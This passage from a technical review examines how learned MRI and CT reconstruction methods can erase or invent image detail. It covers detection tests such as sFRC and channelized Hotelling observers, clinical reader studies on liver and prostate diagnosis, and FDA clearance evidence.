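The simplest run-time check is the data-consistency residual, ‖Ax̂ − y‖, where x̂ is the reconstruction. If it is much larger than the noise, the network has probably altered something that the scanner measured, or the forward model is wrong. A small residual is weaker evidence, because false details in the null space of A do not change it. Patient motion corrupts the measurements, so an image that fits them closely has a small residual but is wrong.

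Other monitors detect unfamiliar input. *Bayesian model selection and misspecification testing in imaging inverse problems* (2025) uses only the measurements to test whether a diffusion model suits a scan. With a model trained on brain scans, the test separated 50 brain scans from 50 knee scans very well at both fourfold and eightfold acceleration. The alarm threshold was set at the 95th percentile of 50 reference brain scans, so about 5% of ordinary brain scans would trigger a false alarm.

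A knee looks very different from a brain, so the result is weak evidence about how the method would handle a small tumour. No detector that receives only the measurements can distinguish a patient with a lesion from a healthy one who produces the same measurements. A measure of this kind can also improve on unfamiliar data. When Qiu and colleagues tested their CT model on scans from a different dataset, image quality fell for all five methods, but the posterior score improved for two of them.

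A hospital can also take full scans of some patients and count how often the stated intervals were right. The kidney disease paper recommends monitoring this coverage, since a fall from 97% to 22% is a clear sign that a model is outside its operating domain. With 50 full scans and a true coverage of 90%, the measured coverage would typically be off by about 4 percentage points by chance. The hospital would notice a collapse like the one in the kidney models, but it could easily miss a fall to 85%, or a failure confined to a disease that none of the 50 patients has.

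## Do bench tests detect false or missing structures?

In a laboratory, unlike in a hospital, testers can choose objects whose true image they know. Bench tests on these objects can show that a method erases faint structures or distorts small ones. They do not yet show how often this would happen in patients, and the results depend heavily on what the tester looks for.

### Three ways to measure image quality

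Delfino and colleagues describe three kinds of measurement. A computer calculates numerical metrics from the images, usually by comparing them with a reference. The root mean squared error (RMSE), for example, is the typical difference in brightness per pixel. For subjective scores, several radiologists rate each image, often from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), without looking for a particular disease. In a task-based test, a reader or a program does a defined job, such as finding lesions, and the tester checks the results against known answers. Those answers can come from the design of a phantom, another type of scan or a panel of experts.

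These measurements can disagree because RMSE averages over every pixel and a subjective score reflects the overall look, while a diagnosis may depend on a few pixels. To show this, Delfino and colleagues added a simulated lesion to a fastMRI brain image and reconstructed it with a conventional method and a U-Net at fourfold and eightfold acceleration. Both methods showed the lesion at fourfold but lost it at eightfold. The eightfold conventional image was so poor that a radiologist would probably distrust it. The loss in the eightfold U-Net image could be found only by testing for the lesion, because the image looked good enough for a diagnosis and had a lower RMSE than the fourfold conventional image, which still showed the lesion.

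This example covers only one lesion in one image. Neither method recovered the lesion at eightfold acceleration, so the example does not show that the U-Net lost more information than the conventional method. But the U-Net also removed the visible flaws that would have warned the radiologist. Developers often train networks to minimise a metric such as the mean squared error, so a good score on that metric is weak evidence that small lesions survive.

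Task-based tests are the most relevant to patients, but they take the most work. Testers have to establish the right answers and organise the readers, and the result may not apply to other tasks or scanner settings. Doctors use a general-purpose scanner for too many tasks to test them all.

### When is an error plausible?

*Hallucinations in medical devices*, by FDA scientists, defines a hallucination as a plausible error, which can be impactful or benign. The definition excludes errors that users easily recognise and can trace to the device, even if they do harm. For example, it excludes streaks in a CT image caused by a limited range of X-ray angles.

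Plausibility is a matter of degree, and it depends on who or what uses the image and for what task. A radiologist would reject the eightfold conventional brain image, but a program that measures brain volume might process it as usual. A doctor looking for bleeding might overlook a slightly thickened fold in the brain's surface, while a doctor looking for malformed folds might examine it closely and take it for disease.

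Under this definition, a network could be more dangerous than an older method that makes more mistakes. Suppose that in 1,000 scans the older method makes 10 harmful errors and radiologists notice 9 of them, while the network makes 4 and radiologists notice 1. The network leaves 3 harmful errors undetected, compared with 1 for the older method.

Plausibility is hard to measure with bench tests. Comparing an image with its reference reveals an error, but a reader study is needed to show whether readers would believe it. The paper suggests that such studies could set a threshold for plausibility, but it does not conduct one. It recommends measuring how well people or programs perform specific tasks with the images.

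### Scanning for local errors with sFRC

Kc and colleagues developed a test specifically for hallucinations, called sFRC (scanning Fourier ring correlation). The FDA added it to its public catalogue of testing tools in September 2025. The test assumes that hallucinations are usually small and affect mainly medium-sized detail. Most methods get the coarse outlines right, and the finest detail is largely noise. It works as follows:

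1. Cut the reconstruction and a reference image from a full scan into matching square patches, for example 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Split each patch into its spatial frequencies and group them into rings, from coarse patterns to fine ones.
3. For each ring, calculate how well the two patches agree.
4. Find the frequency at which the agreement drops below a set level (0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI).
5. If that frequency is at or below a second limit, the hallucination threshold, draw a red box around the patch.

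The agreement in step 3 is

FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

where F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over all frequencies in ring q. The result is 1 for identical patterns and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

Kc and colleagues set the hallucination threshold using known examples. For CT, they consulted a medical officer, marked false plaques, indentations and distortions in five images, and chose 0.33 cycles per millimetre, the frequency of a pattern that repeats every 3 millimetres. The test flags a patch if the agreement breaks down for patterns coarser than this, and tolerates disagreement limited to finer ones.

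Kc and colleagues tried sFRC on three problems. The first was to sharpen CT images whose resolution they had reduced fourfold. They trained two networks on smooth images from six patients and tested them on 188 slices from a seventh, who had also supplied the five marked images. The test slices came in two versions, one smooth like the training images and one sharper.

| Method | Patches flagged, smooth | Patches flagged, sharp | Peak signal-to-noise ratio, smooth (dB) | Peak signal-to-noise ratio, sharp (dB) |
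|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple interpolation | 36.8% | 39.0% | 33.9 | 32.9 |
| SRGAN network | 3.7% | 6.5% | 36.7 | 33.7 |
| SR-WGAN network | 4.2% | 7.5% | 39.9 | 36.1 |

Both networks had more flagged patches on the unfamiliar sharp images. SR-WGAN had a better signal-to-noise ratio than SRGAN but also more flagged patches. Kc and colleagues say some of the extra flags may be false alarms. One of SRGAN's errors made fat look like air, which could mislead a radiologist because radiologists learn to look for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

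The second problem was MRI of children's brains, tested on 196 patches from four scans. With the plain inverse Fourier transform, sFRC flagged 1% of patches on full data, 11% at twofold acceleration and 31% at threefold. At threefold, it flagged 22% for a U-Net trained on adults and 21% for total variation, so this small test gives no reason to prefer the classical method.

In the third problem, an unrolled network reconstructed a CT image from 36 views. sFRC flagged nothing with a threshold of 0.33 and patches of 64 by 64 pixels, but it flagged several regions with a threshold of 0.5 and patches of 48 by 48. A medical officer helped confirm errors in those regions, including false dark bands and a smoothed bowel wall. The same reconstruction method can pass or fail depending on these settings, so a "hallucination rate" means little unless they are reported with it.

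The rate also includes errors that are not hallucinations under the FDA scientists' definition. Interpolation mostly blurs an image, yet sFRC flagged over a third of the interpolated patches. Kc and colleagues found that ordinary artefacts, such as distortion and heavy noise, make sFRC flag most of an image. They recommend whole-image metrics for such obvious errors.

### How often is sFRC wrong?

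Kc and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate or a miss rate for sFRC. They leave the labeling of its results as right or wrong to future studies with several readers. The closest figure is the 1% of patches (2 of 196) that sFRC flagged on full MRI data. This might approximate the false-positive rate for conventional images, but it does not show how many of the flags on a network's images are false.

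A review of the flagged MRI patches with a medical officer found some anomaly in the overwhelming majority, but the paper acknowledges that losing a minute feature may be acceptable in some clinical uses. The test also misses errors. In one CT slice it missed several, but it flagged the same regions in neighbouring slices.

On its catalogue page, the FDA states that the flagged MRI patches "overlap fully" with regions identified by a separate theoretical method, the hallucination maps of Bhadra and colleagues. The paper, however, reports that the two methods mostly agree, that each detected an error the other missed, and that both missed some errors. Kc and colleagues had used one of the maps to choose the settings, so the agreement is not independent evidence.

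The formula also ignores overall contrast. Suppose a noise-free patch contains only a lesion on an even background, and a network fades the lesion to a fifth of its contrast. Every frequency component of the lesion shrinks by the same factor, which cancels in the formula. The correlation stays at 1, so the test passes an image in which a radiologist might no longer see the lesion.

sFRC needs a reference image from a full scan, so a hospital cannot run the test on a patient who has had only an accelerated scan.

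### Digital phantoms

Developers can avoid the need for patient scans by designing the test object. Tan, Delfino and Zeng (2024), in *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based MRI Reconstruction Using Digital Image Quality Phantoms*, calculated what an ideal MRI scanner would record from simple discs, following the design of a physical phantom from the American College of Radiology. A disc of radius R and brightness I, centred at c, has the exact Fourier transform

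F(k) = I · R · J₁(2πR|k|) / |k| · e^(−2πi k·c)

where k is the spatial frequency and J₁ is a standard mathematical function (a Bessel function). The formula describes a perfectly round disc, so the simulation does not lose detail by dividing the disc into pixels first. Adding the formulas for several discs gives a more complex phantom, and adding random noise gives as many test scans as the tester wants.

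Tan and colleagues made three phantoms. The first is a large disc that tests shape, evenness, ghosting, sharpness and signal-to-noise ratio. The second has rows of tiny discs that test resolution. The third tests whether faint objects remain visible, using 30 discs in 10 spokes, with radii from 3.5 down to 0.75 millimetres. A program compares each disc with a template and counts a spoke as visible only if it detects all three discs in that spoke.

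They used the phantoms to test AUTOMAP, the network that lost image features under attack in 2020. They trained four versions on brain scans from either a weak 0.3-tesla magnet or the 3-tesla scanners in fastMRI, with all or half of the data. The table gives averages over 600 noisy copies of each phantom at the lower of two noise levels.

| Reconstruction | Signal-to-noise ratio | Visible spokes out of 10 |
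|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform, full data | 25.2 | 7.6 |
| AUTOMAP, 0.3-tesla training, full data | 27.1 | 7.1 |
| AUTOMAP, 0.3-tesla training, half the data | 29.5 | 3.3 |
| AUTOMAP, 3-tesla training, full data | 45.7 | 1.4 |
| AUTOMAP, 3-tesla training, half the data | 48.1 | 0.8 |

The two measures rank the five reconstructions in opposite order. Tan and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to smooth the image, which removes noise but can also remove faint detail. The error in the fourth row was avoidable, because the network showed between one and two spokes while the inverse Fourier transform showed more than seven from the same full data. The rows with half the data are harder to interpret because Tan and colleagues did not test a conventional method on the same input.

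The fastMRI training set included slices from above the head that contained only noise, and each of its coils covered a smaller part of the brain, so the difference between the training sets does not show that weak magnets give better training data.

This phantom test detects missing discs but not false ones. Every place that the program checks contains a disc, so a network that drew a disc in all of them would get a perfect score. Tan and colleagues also set the detection limits using conventional images, and the noise in a network's images may differ. They have not yet compared the program's results with those of human readers. Kc and colleagues object more broadly that phantoms made of simple shapes do not show how a network hallucinates on real anatomy.

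### How a model observer works

A model observer is an algorithm that performs a defined detection task in place of human readers. One well-established type is the channelized Hotelling observer (CHO). It needs two sets of images, one with a known faint signal and one without, and works as follows:

1. Pass each image through a few filters, called channels, that respond to patterns of different sizes. This reduces thousands of pixels to a short list of numbers, v.
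2. Calculate Δ, the average difference in v between the two sets, and K, a table of how much noise makes each channel vary and how far the channels vary together.
3. Give each image the score wᵀv, with the weights w = K⁻¹Δ.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the two sets, using d′ = √(ΔᵀK⁻¹Δ).

Suppose a signal raises the first of two channels by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, and the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1. An observer that uses only the first channel has a d′ of 1. If the noise is bell-shaped, it can tell an image with the signal from one without it 76% of the time when shown both. If the noise in the two channels has a correlation of 0.8, the CHO subtracts 0.8 times the second channel from the first, which cancels much of the noise. This raises d′ to 1.67 and the success rate to 88%.

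The CHO's score falls if a network smooths the signal away, even though the signal-to-noise ratio may rise. The score also falls if the network adds a false signal to images that should have none, because they then look more like the images with a real signal. The spoke count in Tan and colleagues' test has no such penalty. But the CHO tests only for a chosen signal, usually in a known place. Kc and colleagues consider such tests too narrow for hallucinations, which vary and are often unpredictable.

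In September 2023 the FDA published LCD-CT, free software that uses the CHO to test how well faint objects show up in CT images produced by reconstruction and noise-removal methods. Manufacturers can use such tests to estimate how far a new method could reduce the radiation dose. Suppose the CHO succeeds 90% of the time with filtered back-projection at full dose, and equally often with a network at 40% of the dose. The manufacturer might then claim a 60% dose reduction. That claim assumes that the result for the test signal also holds for tumours in patients.

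### The dispute over LCD-CT

Xin He, an FDA scientist, disputes the use of the CHO. On 7 August 2025, He and the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) asked the agency to remove LCD-CT from its catalogue. They argued that the method is unfalsifiable because nobody has made a claim for it that evidence could disprove.

The FDA (2026) refused on 4 May. It replied that hypotheses need to be falsifiable, whereas "a method or tool (and its development) is not intrinsically falsifiable". It added that scientists have used model observers to assess image quality for over two decades. Manufacturers do not have to use LCD-CT, and the agency's reviewers treat its results as one piece of evidence among many. The FDA also said that the tool alone cannot support claims about particular patients or diseases. It declined to respond to He and PEER's other requests, including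 one to consider recalling devices, because it considered them outside the correction procedure.

He and PEER asked the agency on 2 June to reconsider. PEER's *Request for Reconsideration of Agency Response to Demand for Correction* (2026) compares LCD-CT to a thermometer, which is also a tool, but one that scientists can test for accuracy. The group argues that it makes no sense to call a tool validated if no result could count against it. Long use does not prove validity either.

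PEER also alleges that manufacturers used the tool to estimate dose reductions for more than 20 FDA-cleared devices. According to the group, the cleared reductions were about 52 to 80%, while later studies generally found only 0 to 25% to be safe. The FDA did not address PEER's figures in its letter. PEER treats this as a failure to dispute the evidence, but the agency had said it would respond only to the request for removal.

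PEER is right that a tool can be shown to be wrong, but the thermometer argument also weakens the group's claim that the CHO is unfalsifiable. Researchers can test the CHO by predicting that it will rank images in the same order as human readers, then comparing the rankings. The FDA cites a 2014 study that compared human and model observers on a CT task.

PEER's objection that the tool has no defined claim is stronger. The FDA's letter does not state what a good LCD-CT score shows about a device, and the agency's catalogue warns that it has not evaluated its tools for "any specific context of use". If the CHO's results match readers' results on faint test objects, that supports using it to rank CT methods on that task. The match does not establish that radiologists would still find liver tumours at a 60% lower dose, because a network may process a tumour surrounded by real anatomy differently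 from a test object. Testing that claim requires readers and images of patients with tumours.

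## What do clinical studies show about diagnoses made from learned reconstructions?

At the same radiation dose, radiologists find about as many liver tumours with learned reconstruction as with an older method. They miss more small tumours when the dose is much lower, even if the network makes the images look clean. In several MRI reader studies, there was little or no loss of accuracy at moderate acceleration. None of these studies is large enough to measure a harm that affects one patient in a thousand.

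### Liver tumours at a lower dose

*Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* (Jensen, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) compared two CT scans, taken in the same breath hold, for each of 51 people with colorectal cancer. The first scan used the standard dose (34.9 milligray on average) and filtered back-projection. The second used a 65% lower dose (12.2 milligray) and deep learning reconstruction. Three radiologists then looked for 161 lesions, 127 of them metastases and 34 benign.

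Delfino and colleagues report that the low-dose images scored slightly higher for quality than the standard-dose images, 3.6 against 3.4 out of 5. But the radiologists found only 136 of the 161 lesions in the low-dose images, compared with 159 in the standard-dose images, and they classified fewer lesions correctly, 108 compared with 129.

Jensen and colleagues report a difference in detection only for lesions of up to 5 millimetres, where the number detected fell from 63 of 65 at the standard dose to 47 at the low dose. They conclude that the low-dose method preserved the detection of larger lesions. But subtracting the small lesions from the totals leaves 96 of 96 larger lesions detected at the standard dose and 89 of 96 at the low dose. If the totals and the small-lesion counts were made in the same way, seven larger lesions were also missed at the low dose.

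Dose and method changed together, so this study cannot show which caused the misses. Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*. They scanned 44 patients with known liver metastases at three doses. They reconstructed every scan twice, once with iterative reconstruction (an older technique that reduces noise in repeated steps) and once with GE's TrueFidelity network at its strongest setting.

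Two radiologists read the images without knowing the dose or the method. A third established the correct answers from the standard-dose scans and all of each patient's earlier and later imaging. A lesion counted as found if at least one reader marked it with intermediate confidence or higher. The table gives the share of lesions found.

| Average dose | All 348 lesions, iterative | All 348 lesions, network | 233 lesions up to 10 mm, iterative | 233 lesions up to 10 mm, network |
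|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.2 milligray | 83.0% | 83.0% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| 7.8 milligray | 63.8% | 65.2% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| 5.1 milligray | 57.8% | 58.9% | 43.8% | 45.1% |

The network reduced image noise by 40% but made no significant difference to detection at any dose. Lowering the dose worsened detection with both methods, so the lower dose is more likely than the network to have caused the misses in the 2022 study. This evidence is indirect because that study used a weaker setting of the network and a different conventional method. The lower-dose scans were also taken slightly later after the contrast injection, which may explain a small part of the decline.

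At every dose, readers found slightly fewer of the 64 lesions of up to 5 millimetres with the network than with iterative reconstruction. Over the three doses, they found 87 of a possible 192 with the network and 96 with iterative reconstruction. The difference could be due to chance, but heavy smoothing would probably erase the smallest lesions first.

The "standard" dose also differed so much between the two studies that the reduced dose in the first was close to the standard dose in the second. A claimed 60% reduction therefore means little unless the manufacturer states the starting dose.

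*Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* compared the same network with the same iterative method and found a better result for the network. One of two readers found significantly more lesions with the network at high strength. In ten patients, both readers found more metastases, and a third reader confirmed this. Any gain at equal dose is therefore probably small and may depend on the reader.

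### How a non-inferiority study works

A small study can easily miss a real difference, so "no significant difference" is weak evidence that a new method is safe. In a non-inferiority study, researchers first choose the largest loss of accuracy they would accept, called the margin. The new method passes only if the whole confidence interval for its loss lies below the margin.

If the two methods are equally accurate, the number of cases needed is about

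n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · d / m²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of cases where the methods give different results. The first number gives a method whose true loss equals the margin at most a 5% chance of passing. The second gives an equally accurate method an 80% chance of passing.

Njølstad and colleagues planned for a margin of 5 percentage points and expected readers to find 95% of lesions. If the two methods miss lesions independently, the proportion of lesions found by only one method, d, is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. The required number of lesions, n, is then 235, which matches their calculation. The formula also assumes that lesions are independent of one another, but the 348 lesions came from only 44 patients, so they carry less information than 348 independent lesions would.

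They then reported ordinary significance tests, but their figures can be roughly checked against the margin. Across all doses, the odds of finding a lesion with the network were 1.11 times those with iterative reconstruction (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.49). Starting from 83% detection, an odds ratio of 0.82 corresponds to about 80%, so the loss at equal dose is unlikely to exceed about 3 points, which is within the margin. Detection fell by 18 points, far more than the margin, when the medium dose with the network replaced the standard dose.

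A narrower margin needs many more cases. With d = 0.1:

| Margin | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | about 250 |
| 1 percentage point | about 6,200 |
| 0.1 percentage points | about 620,000 |

Rare harms are easier to detect if every patient has both kinds of image. Suppose a network erases an important finding in 1 patient in 1,000, while the old method never does and readers make no other errors. The usual test for paired results then reaches significance only if there are at least six such patients. A study with about 7,900 patients has an 80% chance of including at least six.

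If each patient has only one kind of image, detecting a rise in missed findings from 1 to 2 in 1,000 takes about 23,500 patients in each group. Real readers are less consistent than the paired example assumes. They sometimes change their minds about the same image, which can hide a rare effect of the network.

### Interchangeability studies of the knee

Knee patients often do not have surgery that would confirm whether a ligament was torn. An interchangeability study does not need a confirmed diagnosis because it measures how often readers disagree. Suppose two radiologists disagree on 15 of 100 knees when both read conventional images, and on 17 of 100 when one reads the learned reconstruction instead. Disagreement rises by 2 percentage points, and the methods count as interchangeable if the upper confidence limit for that increase is below a chosen margin.

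In 2020, Recht and colleagues at New York University removed data from the scans of 108 patients to simulate acceleration, and six radiologists read both versions. Switching versions would have produced discordant opinions at most 4% of the time for every feature they evaluated. In 2023, Johnson and colleagues from the same group reported a prospective study of 170 patients who each had a conventional and an accelerated scan. Six radiologists read the images, and the researchers judged the two protocols diagnostically equivalent. The accelerated protocol nearly halved scan time.

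The prospective study is stronger evidence because the accelerated data came from a real fast scan, including any motion between the two scans. But both results concern common knee injuries. A false detail in 1 patient in 1,000 would add at most about 0.1 percentage points of disagreement, which neither study could detect. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because the same tear may be missing from both images.

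### When MRI looks better than it reads

In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, research groups reconstructed accelerated brain scans and radiologists assessed the leading entries. The radiologists saw false structures in some of them and often disagreed with each other. Mai and colleagues report agreement of 0.457 and 0.386 on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means identical rankings. One radiologist's preference for an image is therefore a poor guide to what other radiologists would prefer, and an even worse guide to whether the image is accurate.

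van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, tested image quality and cancer detection on the same scans. They used images from 1,535 patients, simulated fourfold and eightfold acceleration, and trained a U-Net to restore the images. A second network, trained on full scans, then looked for likely cancers in 306 test patients.

At fourfold acceleration, the U-Net raised structural similarity from 0.68 to 0.78. The detection score, which is higher when more lesions are found with fewer false alarms, was 1.58 on full scans, 1.29 on simple accelerated reconstructions and 1.33 on the U-Net's images. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. At a threshold that kept sensitivity at 84%, false alarms among patients without a likely cancer rose from 25% on full scans to 46% on accelerated scans.

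The detection network was trained only on full scans, so it may have reacted to an unfamiliar texture even where the tumour was still visible. Van Lohuizen and colleagues chose not to retrain it because radiologists don't retrain for each new technique and retraining could hide the effect of hallucinations. But a radiologist who compared image pairs from 30 patients showed low agreement with the network about which pairs were inconsistent at fourfold acceleration (a kappa of 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and moderate agreement at eightfold (0.4).

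*Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* (van Lohuizen, Fransen and Yiasemis, 2026) found no significant change in the accuracy of eight radiologists at threefold and sixfold acceleration. Because it used human readers, this study is better evidence about doctors than the 2024 result. The paper still calls for prospective study, since performance decreased at higher accelerations.

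Some learned reconstructions do improve diagnosis. In *Zero echo time MRI with deep learning reconstruction and chemical shift correction*, all readers identified bone damage from myeloma, a blood cancer, more accurately on the processed images than on unprocessed images from the same sequence. The processing also corrected an artefact caused by the different signals of fat and water, so the network may not account for all of the improvement. The 2022 liver study also changed two things at once, so its poorer diagnostic results cannot be attributed to either change alone.

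Clinical studies also find artefacts that older methods do not produce. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* describes vertical bands that appeared only in the learned images in routine scans of the nervous system. Raters had no significant preference between the methods on artefacts, and the study found no clear case of hidden disease. Some doctors at the hospital still favoured combining fast learned sequences with conventional ones, which gives them a second image to check. Delfino and colleagues cite a case in which learned reconstructions of a 30-year-old man's hip showed cartilage damage that was not there. This case shows that such errors occur in patients' scans, but a single case cannot show how often.

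### What ordinary validation leaves out

Most studies do not test diagnoses. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 brain MRI studies and found only 18 that recorded both a numerical image score and a reader assessment on the same data. *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration* (2025) found that only four articles, 19% of those reviewed, prospectively demonstrated a product's effect on diagnostic performance.

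*Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues, 2026) is a more typical study. Three readers used five-point scales to rate 75 conventional and 75 learned examinations for qualities such as anatomical sharpness and motion artefacts. The hospital had optimised the conventional protocol for speed and the learned one for quality, so the ratings compare two protocols more than two reconstruction methods. The paper's affiliations include Siemens Healthineers, a scanner manufacturer. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Qurashi, 2026) likewise describes the evidence on diagnostic accuracy in CT as limited and often confined to one hospital or one manufacturer.

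Rare findings are largely missing even from good studies. Njølstad and colleagues recruited only patients with metastases from gastrointestinal cancers, and they warn that the result may not hold for other liver lesions. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* examined a difficult task, judging whether tumour remained after brain surgery, but in only 33 patients. Even with no errors in 33 patients, the true error rate could be as high as about 9%. Hospitals, however, can use learned acceleration for essentially all MRI sequences, body regions and diseases (Haller, 2025, *The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*).

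The usual comparison also does not measure how much a network's image varies from one scan of a patient to the next. Njølstad and colleagues scanned each patient three times, but at three different doses, so if a lesion disappeared in one scan, the cause could have been the dose, the timing or noise. A study that uses only one learned reconstruction per patient cannot show whether a slight change in position would have changed the diagnosis, as rotating the knee did in the attack experiments by Morshuis and colleagues.

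### A study that repeats the noise

Researchers could measure this variation by saving the scanner's raw data and reconstructing it more than once. A study might work as follows:

1. Collect raw data from ordinary patients, and add extra patients with rare but serious findings.
2. Make two copies of each patient's measurements and add different random noise to each, based on the noise recorded by the same scanner.
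3. Reconstruct both copies with the network and with a conventional method.
4. Have radiologists report a fixed list of findings without knowing the method, with several weeks between images of the same patient.
5. Show some identical images twice, to measure how often readers change their minds for no reason.

The main result would be the share of patients whose diagnosis changes between the two copies. Suppose readers change their diagnosis for 6% of patients when they see an identical image twice, for 7% with two conventional reconstructions and for 10% with two from the network. The added noise then accounts for about 1 percentage point with the conventional method and 4 with the network. The study would need to report results for patients with rare findings separately, because it includes more of them than a hospital normally sees.

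The original data already contain noise, so the amount added is a compromise. If the added noise is half as large as the original, each copy is about 12% noisier than a real scan, but the two copies differ from each other only half as much as two real scans would. Researchers should therefore also scan some patients twice. A second MRI scan involves no X-rays, and letting the patient get up between scans would include realistic changes in position. A second CT scan means more radiation, so researchers would have to rely mainly on simulated noise for CT.

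Most of the work is in reading the images. With 1,000 patients, two methods and three readings per method, each radiologist would have to read 6,000 images, which takes 500 hours at five minutes each. A program could instead compare the two reconstructions for each of many more patients and send the pairs with the largest local differences to radiologists. The radiologists should also read a random sample of the remaining pairs, because the low agreement in the prostate study shows that a program can miss differences that matter to a doctor or flag ones that don't.

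If the network erases a lesion from both copies, the diagnosis does not change, so the comparison does not detect the error. The study therefore also needs evidence that does not come from the network, such as a full scan, a biopsy or later imaging. Random noise is also unlikely to match a network's worst-case perturbation, so researchers could also search for harmful changes within the measured range of scanner noise and patient movement, and include the resulting images in the blind reading. They would have to report those results separately from the main rate.

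## How do regulators assess these products, and what weight could instability evidence carry?

Most learned reconstruction products reach US hospitals without a diagnostic study of this kind. Manufacturers mainly use laboratory tests and sample images to show that a new product performs as well as an earlier one. US and EU rules call for robustness but set no limit on instability, and they mention deliberately crafted inputs mainly as cyberattacks. That leaves out scans that go wrong without an attacker, so instability evidence probably belongs in the manufacturer's general risk analysis.

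### The 510(k) route

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. As Delfino and colleagues explain, most imaging devices fall into the middle one, class II, and go through premarket notification, or 510(k). The manufacturer names a similar product already legally on sale, called the predicate. The FDA then decides whether the new product is substantially equivalent to the predicate, meaning as safe and as effective for its stated use. About 1,450 AI-enabled devices have US marketing authorisation, and most took this route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

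The evidence has to support only the stated use, and for many imaging products that use is very general, such as producing images of the whole body. Manufacturers of these products usually submit phantom tests and overall ratings of image quality. For MRI and several other types of scanner, the FDA's guidance also asks for sample clinical images. Manufacturers generally do not submit results for a particular task, such as finding liver tumours, unless they want to claim that task as a specific use.

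Delfino and colleagues defend this policy on practical grounds. A clinical study for every possible use would be too burdensome, the FDA tries to treat similar products consistently, and numerical tests can sometimes replace clinical ones. But they also give an example of a U-Net image that lost a lesion, an error that a numerical test can miss.

Comparison with a predicate also sets a relative standard. If both products blur the same kind of faint lesion, the new one is no worse than the old one, and the comparison gives the manufacturer no reason to fix the problem.

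After clearance, manufacturers must monitor for harmful events and recall faulty products. These safeguards work only if someone notices an error, and a doctor may never notice a false structure that looks real.

### Evidence for two cleared products

Public summaries for two GE HealthCare products show what manufacturers submit. One of them, AIR Recon DL, removes noise and ripple artefacts from MRI images. The FDA (2025) cleared a new version on 23 December 2025 that adds a network for diffusion-weighted scans. These scans measure how freely water moves in tissue and are unrelated to diffusion models.

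Sonic DL reconstructs images at up to twelvefold acceleration. The FDA cleared an extension of the product to three-dimensional scans on 5 June 2025, and Innolitics, a consultancy, has republished the clearance summary with an overview of the tests.

| | AIR Recon DL, new version | Sonic DL, 3D extension |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | Earlier AIR Recon DL | Earlier Sonic DL, for moving images of the heart |
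| Stated use | All anatomies, all ages | Any anatomy, all ages |
| Laboratory tests | Phantom tests of noise, sharpness and faint objects | Digital and physical phantoms, and a model observer |
| Tests on scan data | Artificial objects added to 4 brain scans | Brain volumes measured in 15 full scans |
| Repeated scans | 6 volunteers, each sequence run 4 times | None listed |
| Assessment by readers | 1 radiologist, 34 datasets | Quality scores for 120 image series from 54 people, and for 120 more made from 30 full scans |
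| Perturbation test | None reported | A stability test, with no error rate in the overview |

In the most relevant test of AIR Recon DL, GE added small, hard-to-see artificial objects to the raw data before reconstruction and compared the new version with the old one. The contrast of the objects hardly changed, and they stood out better from the noise. This is good evidence that the new version does not fade such objects more than the old one. But the summary reports this test for only four brains and does not describe a test for false objects.

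GE also scanned volunteers repeatedly, which comes close to the repeated-noise study proposed in the previous section. The water-movement values varied about as much from scan to scan with the new version as with the existing reconstruction. This is evidence that those measurements are stable under ordinary variation, but the test compared numbers from selected regions, so it does not show whether a diagnosis would have changed.

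The radiologist judged the images to be of excellent diagnostic quality, including those from patients with implants. The 34 datasets included 15 of the pelvis and 5 of the brain. Even if the 5 brain datasets came from different patients and none contained an error, the true error rate for brain scans could, at 95% confidence, be as high as 45%.

The Sonic DL evidence is stronger in one respect, because it includes a model-observer test of whether faint objects remained detectable. These objects were about as detectable with Sonic DL at eightfold acceleration as with parallel imaging, a conventional method, at fourfold. At twelvefold, Sonic DL matched parallel imaging at eightfold. These results support the claim that the network recovers more from a fast scan than parallel imaging does. They also show that faint objects become harder to detect as acceleration rises, which GE disclosed.

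Innolitics lists a test of the network's stability and reports a "low risk of hallucination". Its overview does not define hallucination, give a rate, or identify the test as a search for worst-case perturbations. The overview does show that a manufacturer can include stability evidence in a 510(k) submission without a new law. FDA reviewers may have seen more detail on both products, since a public summary is shorter than the full submission.

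### What the FDA asks about robustness

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use" where the risk justifies it. It also recommends repeatability studies where feasible, and separate results for different patient groups, hospitals and types of equipment.

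A rotated knee, a noisier coil and a new scan protocol seem reasonably foreseeable. The draft does not specify how large a change to test, how to search for the most damaging one, or how much error to allow. A manufacturer could therefore follow it by testing a few typical changes and reporting the average loss of quality.

The draft covers deliberately altered inputs under cybersecurity, where it calls them "model evasion". It recommends security tests including fuzz testing, which feeds malformed data to the software to see whether it fails, and penetration testing, which checks whether an intruder can get in. Neither is designed to find a small, well-formed change in the measurements that makes a lesion disappear. The draft also suggests adversarial training and calls for manufacturers to explain how they handle any loss of accuracy.

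The guidance is not binding, and the FDA has not yet issued the final version. It is on the "B-list" of the agency's guidance agenda, which holds lower-priority topics. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who directs the agency's device centre, said the FDA still plans to issue it.

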